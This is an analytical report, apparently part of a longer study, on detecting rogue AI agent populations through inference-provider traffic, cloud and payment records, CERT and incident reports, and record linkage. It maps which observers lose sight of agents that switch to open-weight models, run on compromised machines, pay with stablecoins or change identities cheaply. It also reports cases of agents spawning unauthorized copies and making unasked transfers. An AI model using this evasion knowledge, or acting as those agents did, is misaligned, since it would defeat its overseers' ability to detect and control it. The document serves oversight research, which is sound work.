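The threat reports are better evidence of what developers can catch than of how fast they catch it. The three weeks and the month are how long the thieves used the keys, not necessarily how long Anthropic took to notice. Anthropic may have spotted them sooner and watched for a while, or the keys' owners may have raised the alarm. OpenAI's June report gives no detection times.

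Even a delay of a few days could be too long. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours, according to Anthropic. Another criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. People chose the targets in these campaigns, but AI did much of the work, so agents acting without human direction would not obviously be slower.

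Developers also depend on outsiders for leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside its own detection tools and enforcement team. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. It also acknowledges that it can't see what happens to an influence operation's material after it leaves its platform. Developers would have the same difficulty following a rogue agent's actions on other people's systems, unless the agent sent the results back to the model.

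All of these are cases that developers caught and chose to publish. Anthropic analyzed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, those for which it had enough detail. Nobody knows how many similar accounts went unnoticed, so the reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate. They also describe people misusing models, and an agent population that no person directs might be easier or harder to find.

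### The twelve traces

Bollinger and colleagues identified twelve traces that AI systems outside human control might leave. They rated how feasible each would be to monitor and how much it would help detection, mainly with outside investigators in mind. They based the ratings on published research and interviews with 14 experts.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, reported by users, of goal-directed, non-compliant or manipulative behavior | High | High |
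| Output far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Outbound traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the real scope of an agent's work | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
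| Activity in public code repositories and exposed use of unapproved AI tools, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security and supply chains, checked before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical fingerprints of agent infrastructure, such as preferred domains | Medium | Medium |
| Odd decisions, such as routes no human would take or replayed training data | Medium | Medium |
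| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Several of the best-rated traces would be of little use for detecting a rogue population. User-reported transcripts score high on both counts, but agents with nobody in charge have no user to report their conversations. Comparing an agent's explanations with its actions also requires an operator who receives the explanations. These traces are better suited to detecting drift in authorized agents.

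Copying across infrastructure is the trace closest to the definition of a rogue population, and the only one with a low feasibility rating. Access to non-public records would raise the rating to high, so the evidence probably exists in cloud providers' files. However, one interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily.

### Traffic to inference providers

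Inference providers are worth watching because few organizations have the hardware to run models near the frontier. The cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that running such a model takes at least eight to sixteen GPUs in a standard setup, and seventy-two or more for some designs. An agent that wants the best reasoning therefore has to send a request to one of a few companies at every reasoning step. Each request produces a connection to a known address, often after a lookup in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The agent still needs this connection if it changes its name, server or writing style.

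The cost of running agents supports the same conclusion. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a highly active agent could generate five million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, for about $75. A hundred such agents would cost $7,500 a day, so a sizable population would either be a substantial customer for some company or be stealing a substantial amount of service. One interviewee expected rising memory prices to push advanced AI further toward the big cloud companies.

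The argument is strong on where the evidence must be but weaker on whether anyone could recognize it. The director claimed that this is the most reliable detection method, but no one had tested it on a real case. Bollinger and colleagues themselves rate the trace as only moderately feasible, because so much legitimate software now calls AI models that the volume of calls alone means little. In the earlier example, a cloud provider has a million accounts, ten of them rogue. If all ten call a hosted model and so does one ordinary account in five, filtering for that traffic still leaves about 200,000 innocent accounts.

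Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers and model vendors are the ones who can see this traffic. Elsewhere they write that outsiders could monitor it without help from AI companies, which is less convincing because commercial collections of DNS lookups usually record that somebody asked for an address, but not who. Only the inference provider can routinely connect the traffic with the text of the requests.

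The evidence since then is discouraging. OpenAI was both developer and inference provider in the two incidents of 2026, yet it took weeks to recognize what its agents were doing. The thieves in Anthropic's cases sent every request through the supposed choke point, some of them for a month. Both companies held records of the activity while it continued for weeks, although Anthropic may have noticed before it ended. Access to such records is probably the best advantage available against the most capable agents, but it falls well short of reliable detection.

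The hardware premise is weakening too. In the spring, one interviewee said that models on consumer machines had "extremely limited" reasoning. Zhou and Freeman's later tests on household devices suggest that models weaker than frontier models may soon be good enough to copy themselves.

### How each move removes an observer

The less an agent depends on other companies, the fewer of them have records of it.

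| Where the agents run | Inference provider | Cloud provider | Others who may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers, hosted model | Prompts, replies, account, key | Account, bills, load, traffic to the model | Payment firms, websites |
| Rented servers, open-weight model | No provider involved | Account, larger GPU bills, load, traffic | Payment firms, websites |
| Compromised machines, hosted model | Prompts and replies, perhaps under a stolen key | Nothing, unless a victim is a customer | Victims, websites |
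| Compromised machines, open-weight model | No provider involved | Nothing, unless a victim is a customer | Victims, websites |
| Privately owned machines, open-weight model | No provider involved | Nothing | Internet provider, websites |

Investigators lose the most when an agent switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one, because the only company that could read its requests no longer receives them. People already do this. In the February case that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The operation apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI knew this only because the user later asked ChatGPT to help edit status reports.

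The switch helps investigators somewhat if the agents want a capable model, because renting a machine with eight GPUs is much rarer than renting a small server. The cloud provider might examine such a rental more closely, but it would still have to distinguish the agents from startups renting the same machine.

In an intermediate case, agents divide their work among several hosted models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study the detection of AI-run cyberattacks, cite an intrusion into Mexican government and water utility systems in which the attackers paired OpenAI's models with Claude. Each developer can still see its own share of the prompts, but only that share, and it may look harmless.

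Agents running on compromised machines leave no sign-up or billing records. Most of the evidence has to come from the victims, and it is scattered because each machine has a different owner. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that an agent might repair the flaw it came in through to keep other intruders out. Human attackers have done this for years, contrary to the paper's suggestion that it would have no direct equivalent in human attacks. An unexplained repair would therefore be good evidence of a break-in but poor evidence that an AI was responsible.

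Agents on privately owned machines leave the least evidence. If the owner knowingly runs the agents, or started them and lost interest, nobody else has access to the computer. An engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that, from outside, such an agent's activity looks the same as a person using the same device. The only visible sign may be reports from people or websites the agent contacts.

### Checking customers and identifying agents

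Checking who is renting a computer can help identify a rogue population, which by definition has no responsible person behind it. Cloud providers have faced much looser rules on identity checks than banks. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when foreigners used their machines to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. By mid-2025 it had not issued a final rule, and providers largely decided for themselves how much to ask customers.

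Checks at sign-up would make accounts harder to open, but criminals already get through them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Sign-up checks also wouldn't stop agents from taking over a legitimate customer's account. A rule that covered only large GPU rentals would be the cheapest to enforce, but it would miss agents that rent a small server and use a hosted model for their reasoning.

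Identifying the agent is a separate problem. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, explain that online identity is built around accounts, so services attribute an action to the person whose credentials or IP address appear in the log. An agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services, including some actions through other agents. The log will show the account, but not which agent acted or who authorized it. Tang and Saadé want records that follow an agent across systems and include where it came from and what it had permission to do.

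Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose starting more narrowly, with agent identifiers for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Each identifier would be a lasting, cryptographically verifiable credential that an agent attaches to its traffic. A power grid operator could then log which agents connected and on whose behalf. Almost no such data exists at present, according to the proposal. Its recommendations include agreeing on common standards before companies settle on incompatible ones, and government requirements or incentives for infrastructure operators to adopt them. Any wide system is therefore still some way off.

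A rogue agent is unlikely to carry an identifier, so identifiers would help mainly by marking legitimate agents. If nearly all legitimate agents carried one, an operator could concentrate on automated traffic without identifiers and would have far less innocent traffic to rule out. If only half did, a missing identifier would be very weak evidence that an agent was rogue. Thieves could also steal identifiers, as they now steal API keys, and a rogue agent using a stolen one would appear in the logs as a company's authorized software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore also call for investment in stronger runtime attestation, which checks that the program presenting a credential is the one it was issued to.

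## What payment firms, CERTs and website operators can see

Agents that rent servers or buy access to a model have to pay, so a payment firm may have a record of agents whose machines and prompts nobody is checking. Bollinger and colleagues saw financial intelligence as a complement to technical traces, mainly for spotting odd bills and odd purchases of computing power. OpenAI's agents paid for nothing in the incidents of 2026, so the best evidence on payment records comes from how financial firms deal with human criminals.

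### One payment by card

Suppose an agent rents a server for $57 and pays with a card in a person's name. The cloud provider sends the card details to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for many merchants. The processor usually stores the amount, an email address, the buyer's network address and some browser or device details. It passes the payment request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which records the card number, the time, the merchant and a code for the merchant's line of business. The bank that issued the card then approves the payment. It knows the cardholder's name and spending history.

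A payment firm cannot trace a payment to a server on its own. The payment may include an order number, but only the cloud provider can look up which machines that number refers to.

The link to a person lasts longer but can be misleading. The issuing bank can name the cardholder at once, but if the card is stolen, that person is a victim. If a company gave the card to an agent for legitimate work, the name leads to an employer who may believe the agent is still doing its job. Banks often learn that a card was stolen when the cardholder complains, and Visa generally allows 120 days to dispute a fraudulent charge.

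A payment processor can see the same card or device at a cloud provider, a domain seller and an AI developer, so it is the best placed of these companies to notice a pattern. But its fraud software flags payments that someone is likely to dispute, so a rogue agent that pays its bills with money it controls would look like a good customer.

### One payment by stablecoin

In the earlier invented case, the agents sent $340 in stablecoins from a nine-day-old wallet to a payment firm, which converted it to dollars to pay the server bill. Anyone can create such a wallet without giving a name. The blockchain, a public ledger, permanently records the sending and receiving wallet addresses, the amount and the time, but not a name, a network address or what the money was for.

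Blockchain analysis companies, such as Chainalysis, label known addresses and group those that seem to have the same owner. An analyst could trace the $340 back to its source and look for other wallets funded from it. If forty agents shared one source of funds, anyone who knew one address might find the rest. No outsider could do this with card records. But somebody has to supply the first address, and the grouping is an inference that can be wrong.

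Cryptocurrency payments can usually be traced on a public blockchain only until they reach an exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' coins. After that, only the exchange can tell whose money went where.

| Observer | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Card processor | Card, amount, email, device and network address, across many merchants | Which servers the payment covered |
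| Card network | Card number, merchant, amount, time | Usually the buyer's device, and what the buyer bought |
| Card issuer | Cardholder's name and spending history | Whether the cardholder, a thief or an agent made the payment |
| Blockchain analyst | Every transfer to and from an address | Names, servers, and movements inside an exchange |
| Exchange or payment firm | Identity documents, logins, wallet and bank details | What the customer's servers do |
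| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its coin, with the power to freeze them | Names of anyone who did not buy from it directly |

The United States has recently dropped several plans to collect more of the missing information. In October the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) dropped a proposed rule on mixers, services that pool users' coins to obscure who paid whom. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that it also dropped a 2020 proposal on wallets that people hold themselves rather than through an exchange. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN withdrew another 2020 proposal, which would have lowered the amount at which cross-border transfers must carry identifying information from $3,000 to $250 and applied the requirement to cryptocurrency.

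FinCEN also ended its requirement that US companies report their owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That removes one way to find the person behind a company account. A name on file can be false or stolen, so these rules would have given investigators more leads but might not have identified anyone.

### Payment systems built for agents

Until recently, a program that made small payments at all hours stood out. Since 2025, payment companies have been building systems for exactly that.

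If merchants adopt them widely, some payment systems built for agents could help a card network distinguish an authorized agent from a program using only a card number. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that replace the card number with a token assigned to a particular agent and usable only within limits the cardholder sets. In September 2025, Google introduced a protocol in which the user signs a digital "mandate" recording what the agent may buy, and OpenAI and Stripe introduced one that lets agents complete purchases from merchants. Like the agent identifiers that Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed, though, a token mostly helps to clear legitimate agents. A rogue agent could still be using a token that its former owner never canceled.

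Other payment systems ask for less information about the buyer. Coinbase's x402, released in May 2025, lets a website reply to a request with a price. The agent's software signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request, and the site delivers the page or data. The buyer needs no account, so the site's operator may see only a wallet and a network address. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo followed with a protocol for machine payments in March 2026.

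Lawful use of these systems makes rogue payments harder to pick out. Suppose ten rogue wallets buy computing power around the clock. If 90 lawful wallets do the same, one in ten of the wallets that fit the pattern is rogue. If lawful agents raise the number of lawful wallets to 10,000, the rogue share falls to about one in a thousand, even though the rogue agents behave as before.

### Suspicious activity reports

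A suspicious activity report usually begins when software flags a transaction. An analyst looks at the customer's history and, if the transaction still seems suspicious, writes an account of what happened and sends it to FinCEN. The law bars the firm from telling the customer about the report. The analyst can include network addresses and wallet details, which could help connect the payment to a server.

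Firms filed 4.8 million such reports in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* put the ten largest filers' share at about 45%.

Small rogue populations could easily go unreported under this system. A US bank generally has to report suspicious transactions only when they total at least $5,000, and the threshold is usually $2,000 for money services businesses, which include many exchanges and remittance firms. Firms may report smaller sums, but an analyst has little reason to report a $340 payment for servers. The firm also has to suspect a crime, and the payment records of an agent that earns money from freelance coding and spends it on hosting may show no sign of one.

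#### Why a report can arrive late

A firm has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that justify a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If an agent makes a payment on March 1, a monthly review flags the account on March 31, and an analyst concludes on April 14 that the facts justify a report, a report with no suspect is due by June 13, 104 days after the payment. Firms are supposed to phone law enforcement about urgent matters, but an analyst would first have to recognize the urgency.

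Banks sometimes take longer to report payments. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* described a study of 2024 payments, some of which banks did not report until July 2025, at least six months later. FinCEN published an advisory on Iranian shadow banking in June 2025, so some of the late reports may have come from banks that rechecked old payments once they knew what to look for.

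The filing system itself can fail. In November, FinCEN took some systems offline after a cyber incident and extended the deadline for certain filings to December 30 (Lojo, 2026, *FinCEN Takes Systems Offline After Cyber Incident*).

#### Who reads them

In the 2025 fiscal year, 464 US agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool, and searches of FinCEN's data by all routes totaled 63.9 million. Most users seem to look up people they already suspect. Of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in some kind of report to FinCEN, but only 11.7% began with such a report. According to the IRS, teams in 94 federal court districts also meet regularly to pick out reports worth pursuing as new leads. To find a rogue agent this way, they would have to know what its payments look like.

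FinCEN can gather reports on a new threat by asking financial firms to include a set phrase, so that investigators can find them all with one search. It did this in November 2024 in an alert about criminals using deepfakes against financial firms. It could do the same for suspected rogue agents within days, but the search would find only the cases that analysts recognized.

FinCEN has also been trying to reduce the number of reports. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* described October 2025 guidance meant to cut unnecessary filings and focus effort on the reports most useful to law enforcement. Fewer reports would make each one easier to notice, but a rogue population's first payments would probably be among the small, ambiguous cases that firms stop reporting.

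Financial firms can act much faster when a victim complains. A FinCEN program works with foreign counterparts to stop stolen money on its way abroad. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it in the 2025 fiscal year, and its partners froze half of that. Theft by rogue agents might trigger such a response, but when agents spend their own earnings, there is no victim to complain.

### How financial firms pool their suspicions

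Different financial firms often see different sides of the same activity. FinCEN studied 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025. It found that money services businesses filed about 97% of them, and that they filed most of these partly because the sender and recipient had no verifiable family connection. Banks filed about 3%, but their reports covered 61% of the money, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That is roughly $8,000 per report for the money services businesses and $1.5 million for the banks. A rogue population's spending might be split in a similar way, with a payment firm seeing small transfers and that firm's bank seeing a single pooled balance.

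Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial firms share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 firms had registered by the 2025 fiscal year. Only about 1,690 mentioned the program in a suspicious activity report, and the 65,480 reports that mentioned it were about 1.4% of the total. The report counts understate the program's use somewhat, because firms don't file a report when they share information and decide a customer is innocent.

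Under a related power, section 314(a), law enforcement agencies can use FinCEN to ask thousands of firms at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies searched for 6,883 subjects this way and got 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. An investigator of rogue agents would want to run a similar search, but this one only works for people and companies whose names an agency already has, and it requires evidence of terrorism or money laundering.

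The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which began in 2015, brings bank staff together with police and regulators to work on live cases. The National Crime Agency, which runs it, says it has supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £86 million. Its member banks identified over 7,400 suspect accounts, though that total doesn't show how many they would have found on their own. But the taskforce lets an investigator explain a new pattern to several banks at once, which would be useful for a threat that no bank has seen before.

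COSMIC, a digital platform that Singapore's central bank opened with six large banks in April 2024, is more automatic. A bank can ask another about a customer who shows certain warning signs, send information unprompted, or place an alert for all six when the signs are strong enough. The platform initially covered shell companies, abuse of trade finance, and financing for weapons of mass destruction. A rogue agent with a small personal account would fall outside all three categories.

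All of these arrangements center on financial firms. A bank can use them to compare a strange account with another bank's records, but the cloud providers and AI developers that could say what the account was used to pay for don't take part. In principle, they could also use the techniques that let banks match customer data without revealing it.

### What reaches a CERT

A national CERT receives reports from victims by email or web form, and from foreign CERTs about machines in its country. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, also sends national CERTs daily lists of infected or exposed systems. Shadowserver's lists come in a format that software can sort, but a victim's report may be a paragraph with a few log lines attached.

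CERT incident report forms concentrate on damage. Under US notification guidelines, federal agencies report how badly an incident has affected services and data, how many systems are involved, when it was detected and where on the network it was. They also report how the attacker got in, but can answer "unknown" in a first report. That is sensible, since a CERT would rather get an incomplete report early than wait for a full one.

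Victims report the effects of an attack because they can't see who or what is behind it. In May, someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The library's operators could see that the packages were harmful, but not that AI agents in an OpenAI test had sent them. Outside researchers made that connection in September, as Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agents traced as the power to check spreads*. Victims also have more urgent work than finding the source, such as removing the packages and warning users, and they would naturally assume the attacker was human.

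A CERT may learn the cause of an incident from the company responsible. CERT-EU, which serves the European Union's institutions, covered the Hugging Face break-in and three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models in a monthly brief, and credited its accounts of them to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a rogue population caused an incident, there might be no company able to explain it.

### What current incident forms leave out

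*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) examines what a report should contain when someone has attacked or taken over an AI agent. The paper drew on 23 experts from universities and industry and found no security reporting standard for agents. Existing proposals cover either AI systems in general or agent incidents unrelated to security. A report on an ordinary AI system may need only the input and output, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look harmless.

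The experts therefore wanted reports to include the whole sequence, with the agent's messages, its reasoning and everything it read or changed. They also wanted reports to distinguish what the designers allowed from what happened. For example, an agent might have had access to twenty tools but used only three, or it might have been allowed to act alone even though a person approved every step.

Most of this information would come from the company operating the agent. A rogue population has no such company, so a hub would have to look for each item elsewhere.

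| Item missing from current forms | What it would show | Who might have it for a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | What the agent was trying to do | An inference provider, if it uses one |
| Tools used, with inputs and results | Each action in order | Whoever controls the machine it runs on; victims see some effects |
| Chain of delegation | Which person or agent started the activity | The original developer or user, for the first link |
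| Identity and login tokens | Whose authority it acted under | The services that accepted them |
| Messages between agents | Whether several worked together | Whoever hosts the channel, as DseWiki's owner did |

A victim could fill in very few of these. Simpler details may be the most useful additions to a victim's form for a CERT trying to connect reports, such as exact times with the time zone, full network addresses, and unedited copies of any text the visitor left. Hugging Face and OpenAI used details like these to make their link.

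Protecting privacy, however, means reporting less detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardized reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that no single company stands out. That would make firms more willing to file, but a report listed only as "unauthorized access, cloud service" omits the server name that could match it to another report. The paper allows the level of detail to vary by reader, so a hub might receive the full version and the public the broad one.

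The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only once there is harm, so a compromised agent that has not yet caused any need not be reported. The act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this period may end before anyone recognizes a slow compromise. An agent that can write to its own logs may also alter them, which is why the experts wanted tamper-resistant records.

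### Website logs and complaints

A web server normally records each visitor's network address, the time, the page requested and a line of text in which the visitor's software identifies itself, though the software can put anything there. The site also has the text of anything the visitor posts, which was the most important evidence on DseWiki.

Some widely used Linux systems delete web server logs after 14 days by default. DseWiki's main activity stopped 74 days before the researchers published, so by then a site with those settings would still have had the posts but not the IP addresses needed to trace them.

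Site owners also deal with a lot of ordinary automated traffic. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers collecting material for AI. An owner whose site slows down will probably blame such a crawler, usually correctly, and block it. Some owners complain on blogs or forums, where others can compare incidents, but that is hard to do when a complaint leaves out the IP addresses and times.

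### Incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's monitor, which is built from news articles, listed about 14,800 incidents and hazards in the spring. These range from chatbots giving bad advice to AI-powered gun turrets, and very few would be relevant to a rogue population.

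Because the databases rely on the news, they include an event only after a journalist has found it interesting enough to report, and journalists are unlikely to cover an unexplained batch of server rentals. The databases can also take days, weeks or months to add a report, so they are more useful for studying past cases than for raising an alarm.

Using AI to sort the reports could speed this up. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared a language model's classifications with those of human reviewers, but ten incidents are too few to show how often the model would miss something important.

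### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience built its Loss of Control Observatory to avoid depending on news coverage. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, it searches the social network X for posts in which people share evidence of AI systems misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of results, from October 2025 to March 2026.

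The search returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, cut these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 on how good its evidence was, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left the 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

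In a test on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring about the scoring, but the experts had the same screenshots as the model and could not check whether the screenshots were real. Most of the 698 incidents are also fairly weak, with 516 at the minimum score of 5, one at 8 and none at 9.

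The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. More misbehavior could explain this, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be because more people were using agents or users were posting screenshots more often. Without knowing how many conversations went well, nobody can turn the count into a rate.

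Later figures need the same care. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave 306 incidents for July and 158 for June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) called this a record pace. But the Observatory had already counted 319 in the 32 days to March 12, so unless its method has changed, the July count was roughly back to its late-winter level. The OECD's monitor entered the whole July total as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so comparing totals between databases would mean little.

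AI companies' records appear to be far larger than the public counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that quotes Axios. The episodes may vary widely in seriousness, so the figure is a better guide to what the public counts miss than to the level of danger.

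The Observatory would miss agents that have no user to post about them, and companies often forbid their staff to share such material. It could still help at the very beginning, while somebody is watching. Transcripts can also show what other records cannot. In one case, an agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, but the blockchain showed only a transfer.

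In another case, an agent called JARVIS set up a second agent, VISION, on rented Amazon servers without asking its user. The user found out, and somebody posted the evidence. If nobody had noticed, the only traces might have been some extra activity in a cloud account and a slightly larger card payment at the end of the month.

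## Establishing that separate records concern the same agents

In a case like VISION's, different companies would hold the records of the cloud account and the card payment, under different labels. A cloud provider organizes its records by account number, a payment firm by card or wallet, and an AI developer by API key, while a website has only a visitor's network address. Each label is nearly useless outside the company that holds it. If an AI developer sent a cloud provider a list of suspicious API keys, the provider normally couldn't match them to its accounts, even if it was renting servers to the agents that used them.

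Smith and Elliot explain in *Improving record linkage via Occam's razor* that when two data sets lack a common identifier, analysts have to compare whatever details both contain. A payment processor and a cloud provider may both have card details, an email address and the time of a purchase, while a website and an AI developer may have only a network address and a time in common.

Occasionally one detail is almost enough to show that separate records concern the same agents, as it was in July with the credentials that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke. More often the details are weaker, and someone has to work out how strong the evidence is when they are combined.

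### The Fellegi-Sunter method

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter introduced the standard method for matching records, and most modern systems still build on it, according to the online guide *WTF is the Fellegi–Sunter Model?* The method takes one record from each data set and estimates the probability that the two concern the same person, company or, in this case, group of agents.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* defines the three quantities that the calculation uses. Splink is free record-linkage software developed by the UK Ministry of Justice. Lambda is the probability that any two records match, before they are compared. The other two, m and u, differ from field to field. For a field such as the payment card, m is the probability that two records agree on that field if they are a true match, and u is the probability that they agree on it if they are not.

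True matches don't always agree, because people mistype things and have more than one card or email address, so m is usually below 1. u depends on how often unrelated records agree by coincidence. Two strangers may well use the same large network but will hardly ever have the same card number.

Each field then gets a weight:

- if the records agree, log2(m/u)
- if they disagree, log2((1 − m)/(1 − u))

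A weight of 1 doubles the odds of a match, a weight of 3 multiplies them by eight, and a weight of −1 halves them. The analyst adds the weights to the base-2 logarithm of the starting odds, lambda/(1 − lambda). Multiplying the starting odds by the corresponding factors is equivalent and often easier to follow.

### An invented example

Suppose a cloud provider and an AI developer have each flagged 10,000 accounts as unusual. Comparing every account on one list with every account on the other gives 100 million pairs. If the same agents control both accounts in 100 of those pairs, the starting odds that any one pair is a match are about one in a million.

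An analyst looks at a pair of customer records. Both customers log in from the same range of network addresses and name their projects in the same unusual way, but their email addresses differ.

| Field | Result | m | u | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address range | Agrees | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | +5.9 |
| Naming pattern | Agrees | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | +9.0 |
| Email address | Differs | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
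| All three | | | | 21,000 | +14.4 |

Multiplying one in a million by 21,000 gives odds of 0.021 to 1, or about a 2% chance of a match. The chance is low despite two such specific similarities because true matches are so rare among the pairs. Of the roughly 100 million pairs that don't match, about 1,000 will agree on both the address range and the naming pattern by coincidence, while only about 21 of the 100 true matches will show the same combination of results. The analyst would therefore find roughly 1,021 pairs like this one, of which about 21 would be true matches.

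The differing email addresses make little difference, because an m of 0.3 means that 70% of true matches would have different addresses anyway.

Suppose both accounts also paid with the same card, and that a shared card has an m of 0.9 and a u of one in a million. The card multiplies the odds by 900,000, bringing them to about 18,900 to 1 in favor of a match. This value of u may be too low, because thieves sometimes sell the same stolen card to several buyers, so unrelated accounts on the two lists might share cards more often than ordinary customers do. If they did so ten times as often, the odds would still be about 1,890 to 1.

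The matching card would be much less convincing without the other evidence. A search for matching cards alone would find about 90 of the 100 true matches and about 100 coincidental ones.

Some matching software leaves out the starting odds. MDMbox, a program for matching health records, converts the total weight into a score from 0 to 1 as if a match and a non-match were equally likely to begin with. For the pair with a 2% chance, that formula gives 0.99995. Health Samurai, which makes the program, warns users to treat the score as a ranking, not a measured probability. But an abuse team that received the score from another company without the warning could easily think the match was nearly certain.

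#### Where the numbers come from

Real companies would have to estimate m and u. Estimating u is fairly easy. Almost any two accounts picked at random are unrelated, so an analyst can count how often random pairs agree. Estimating m requires some idea of which pairs truly match. Splink can use an algorithm called expectation maximization (Real World Data Science, 2023). The algorithm starts with a guess about which pairs match, calculates m and u from it, uses those values to improve the guess, and repeats until the values barely change.

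Without a confirmed rogue population, nobody could check whether the resulting m was right for agents. When records agree, though, an error in m would matter less than an error in u. Changing the card's m from 0.9 to 0.3 would only cut its contribution to a third, whereas u could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

Fields that tend to agree together cause more trouble, because adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent among matches and among non-matches. Splink's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* advises against combining closely correlated fields, such as city and postcode. In the invented case, the naming pattern might be a hosting company's default, which many of its customers never change. If one in ten unrelated pairs in the same address range also had the same naming pattern, the pattern would multiply the odds by 5 instead of 500. The chance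 of a match would fall from 2% to about one in 4,800.

### Why comparing all customers weakens the result

Comparing all customers could catch agents missing from the original lists, but it greatly increases the number of pairs to check. If two firms each have a million customers, there are a trillion pairs, 10,000 times as many as before. If the original lists already included all the agents' accounts, still only 100 of those pairs are true matches.

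The odds that the pair agreeing on address range, naming pattern and card is a true match were 18,900 to 1 and are now about 1.9 to 1, because about ten unrelated pairs would agree on all three by coincidence, against about 19 true matches. The firms would also share thousands of honest customers, and the software would correctly match their records too, which would not help anyone find rogue agents.

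Computing power is not the main obstacle to linking records. Splink, a record-linkage program, can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute, partly because such programs usually don't compare records that have nothing in common.

Comparing only flagged accounts misses any agent that one of the firms failed to flag. If each firm independently flags half of the agents' accounts, the comparison will miss three quarters of the true pairs. As a compromise, one firm could compare its 10,000 flagged accounts with all of the other's customers. With 100 true pairs, the odds for the pair with the shared card would then be about 189 to 1. This would also find agents that only the first firm had flagged, but the other firm would have to search its whole customer base, including people it has no reason to suspect.

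### Agents that change identities

Everything above assumes that agents keep some details long enough to appear in two companies' records, but new identities can be very cheap. Many services ask new customers for a phone number, to which they send a code, and a gray market sells these verifications. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025: $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracked more than 500 platforms. Cloud providers that require a card or an identity document would be harder to join than a social network, so these prices are a lower limit for most of the accounts rogue agents would need.

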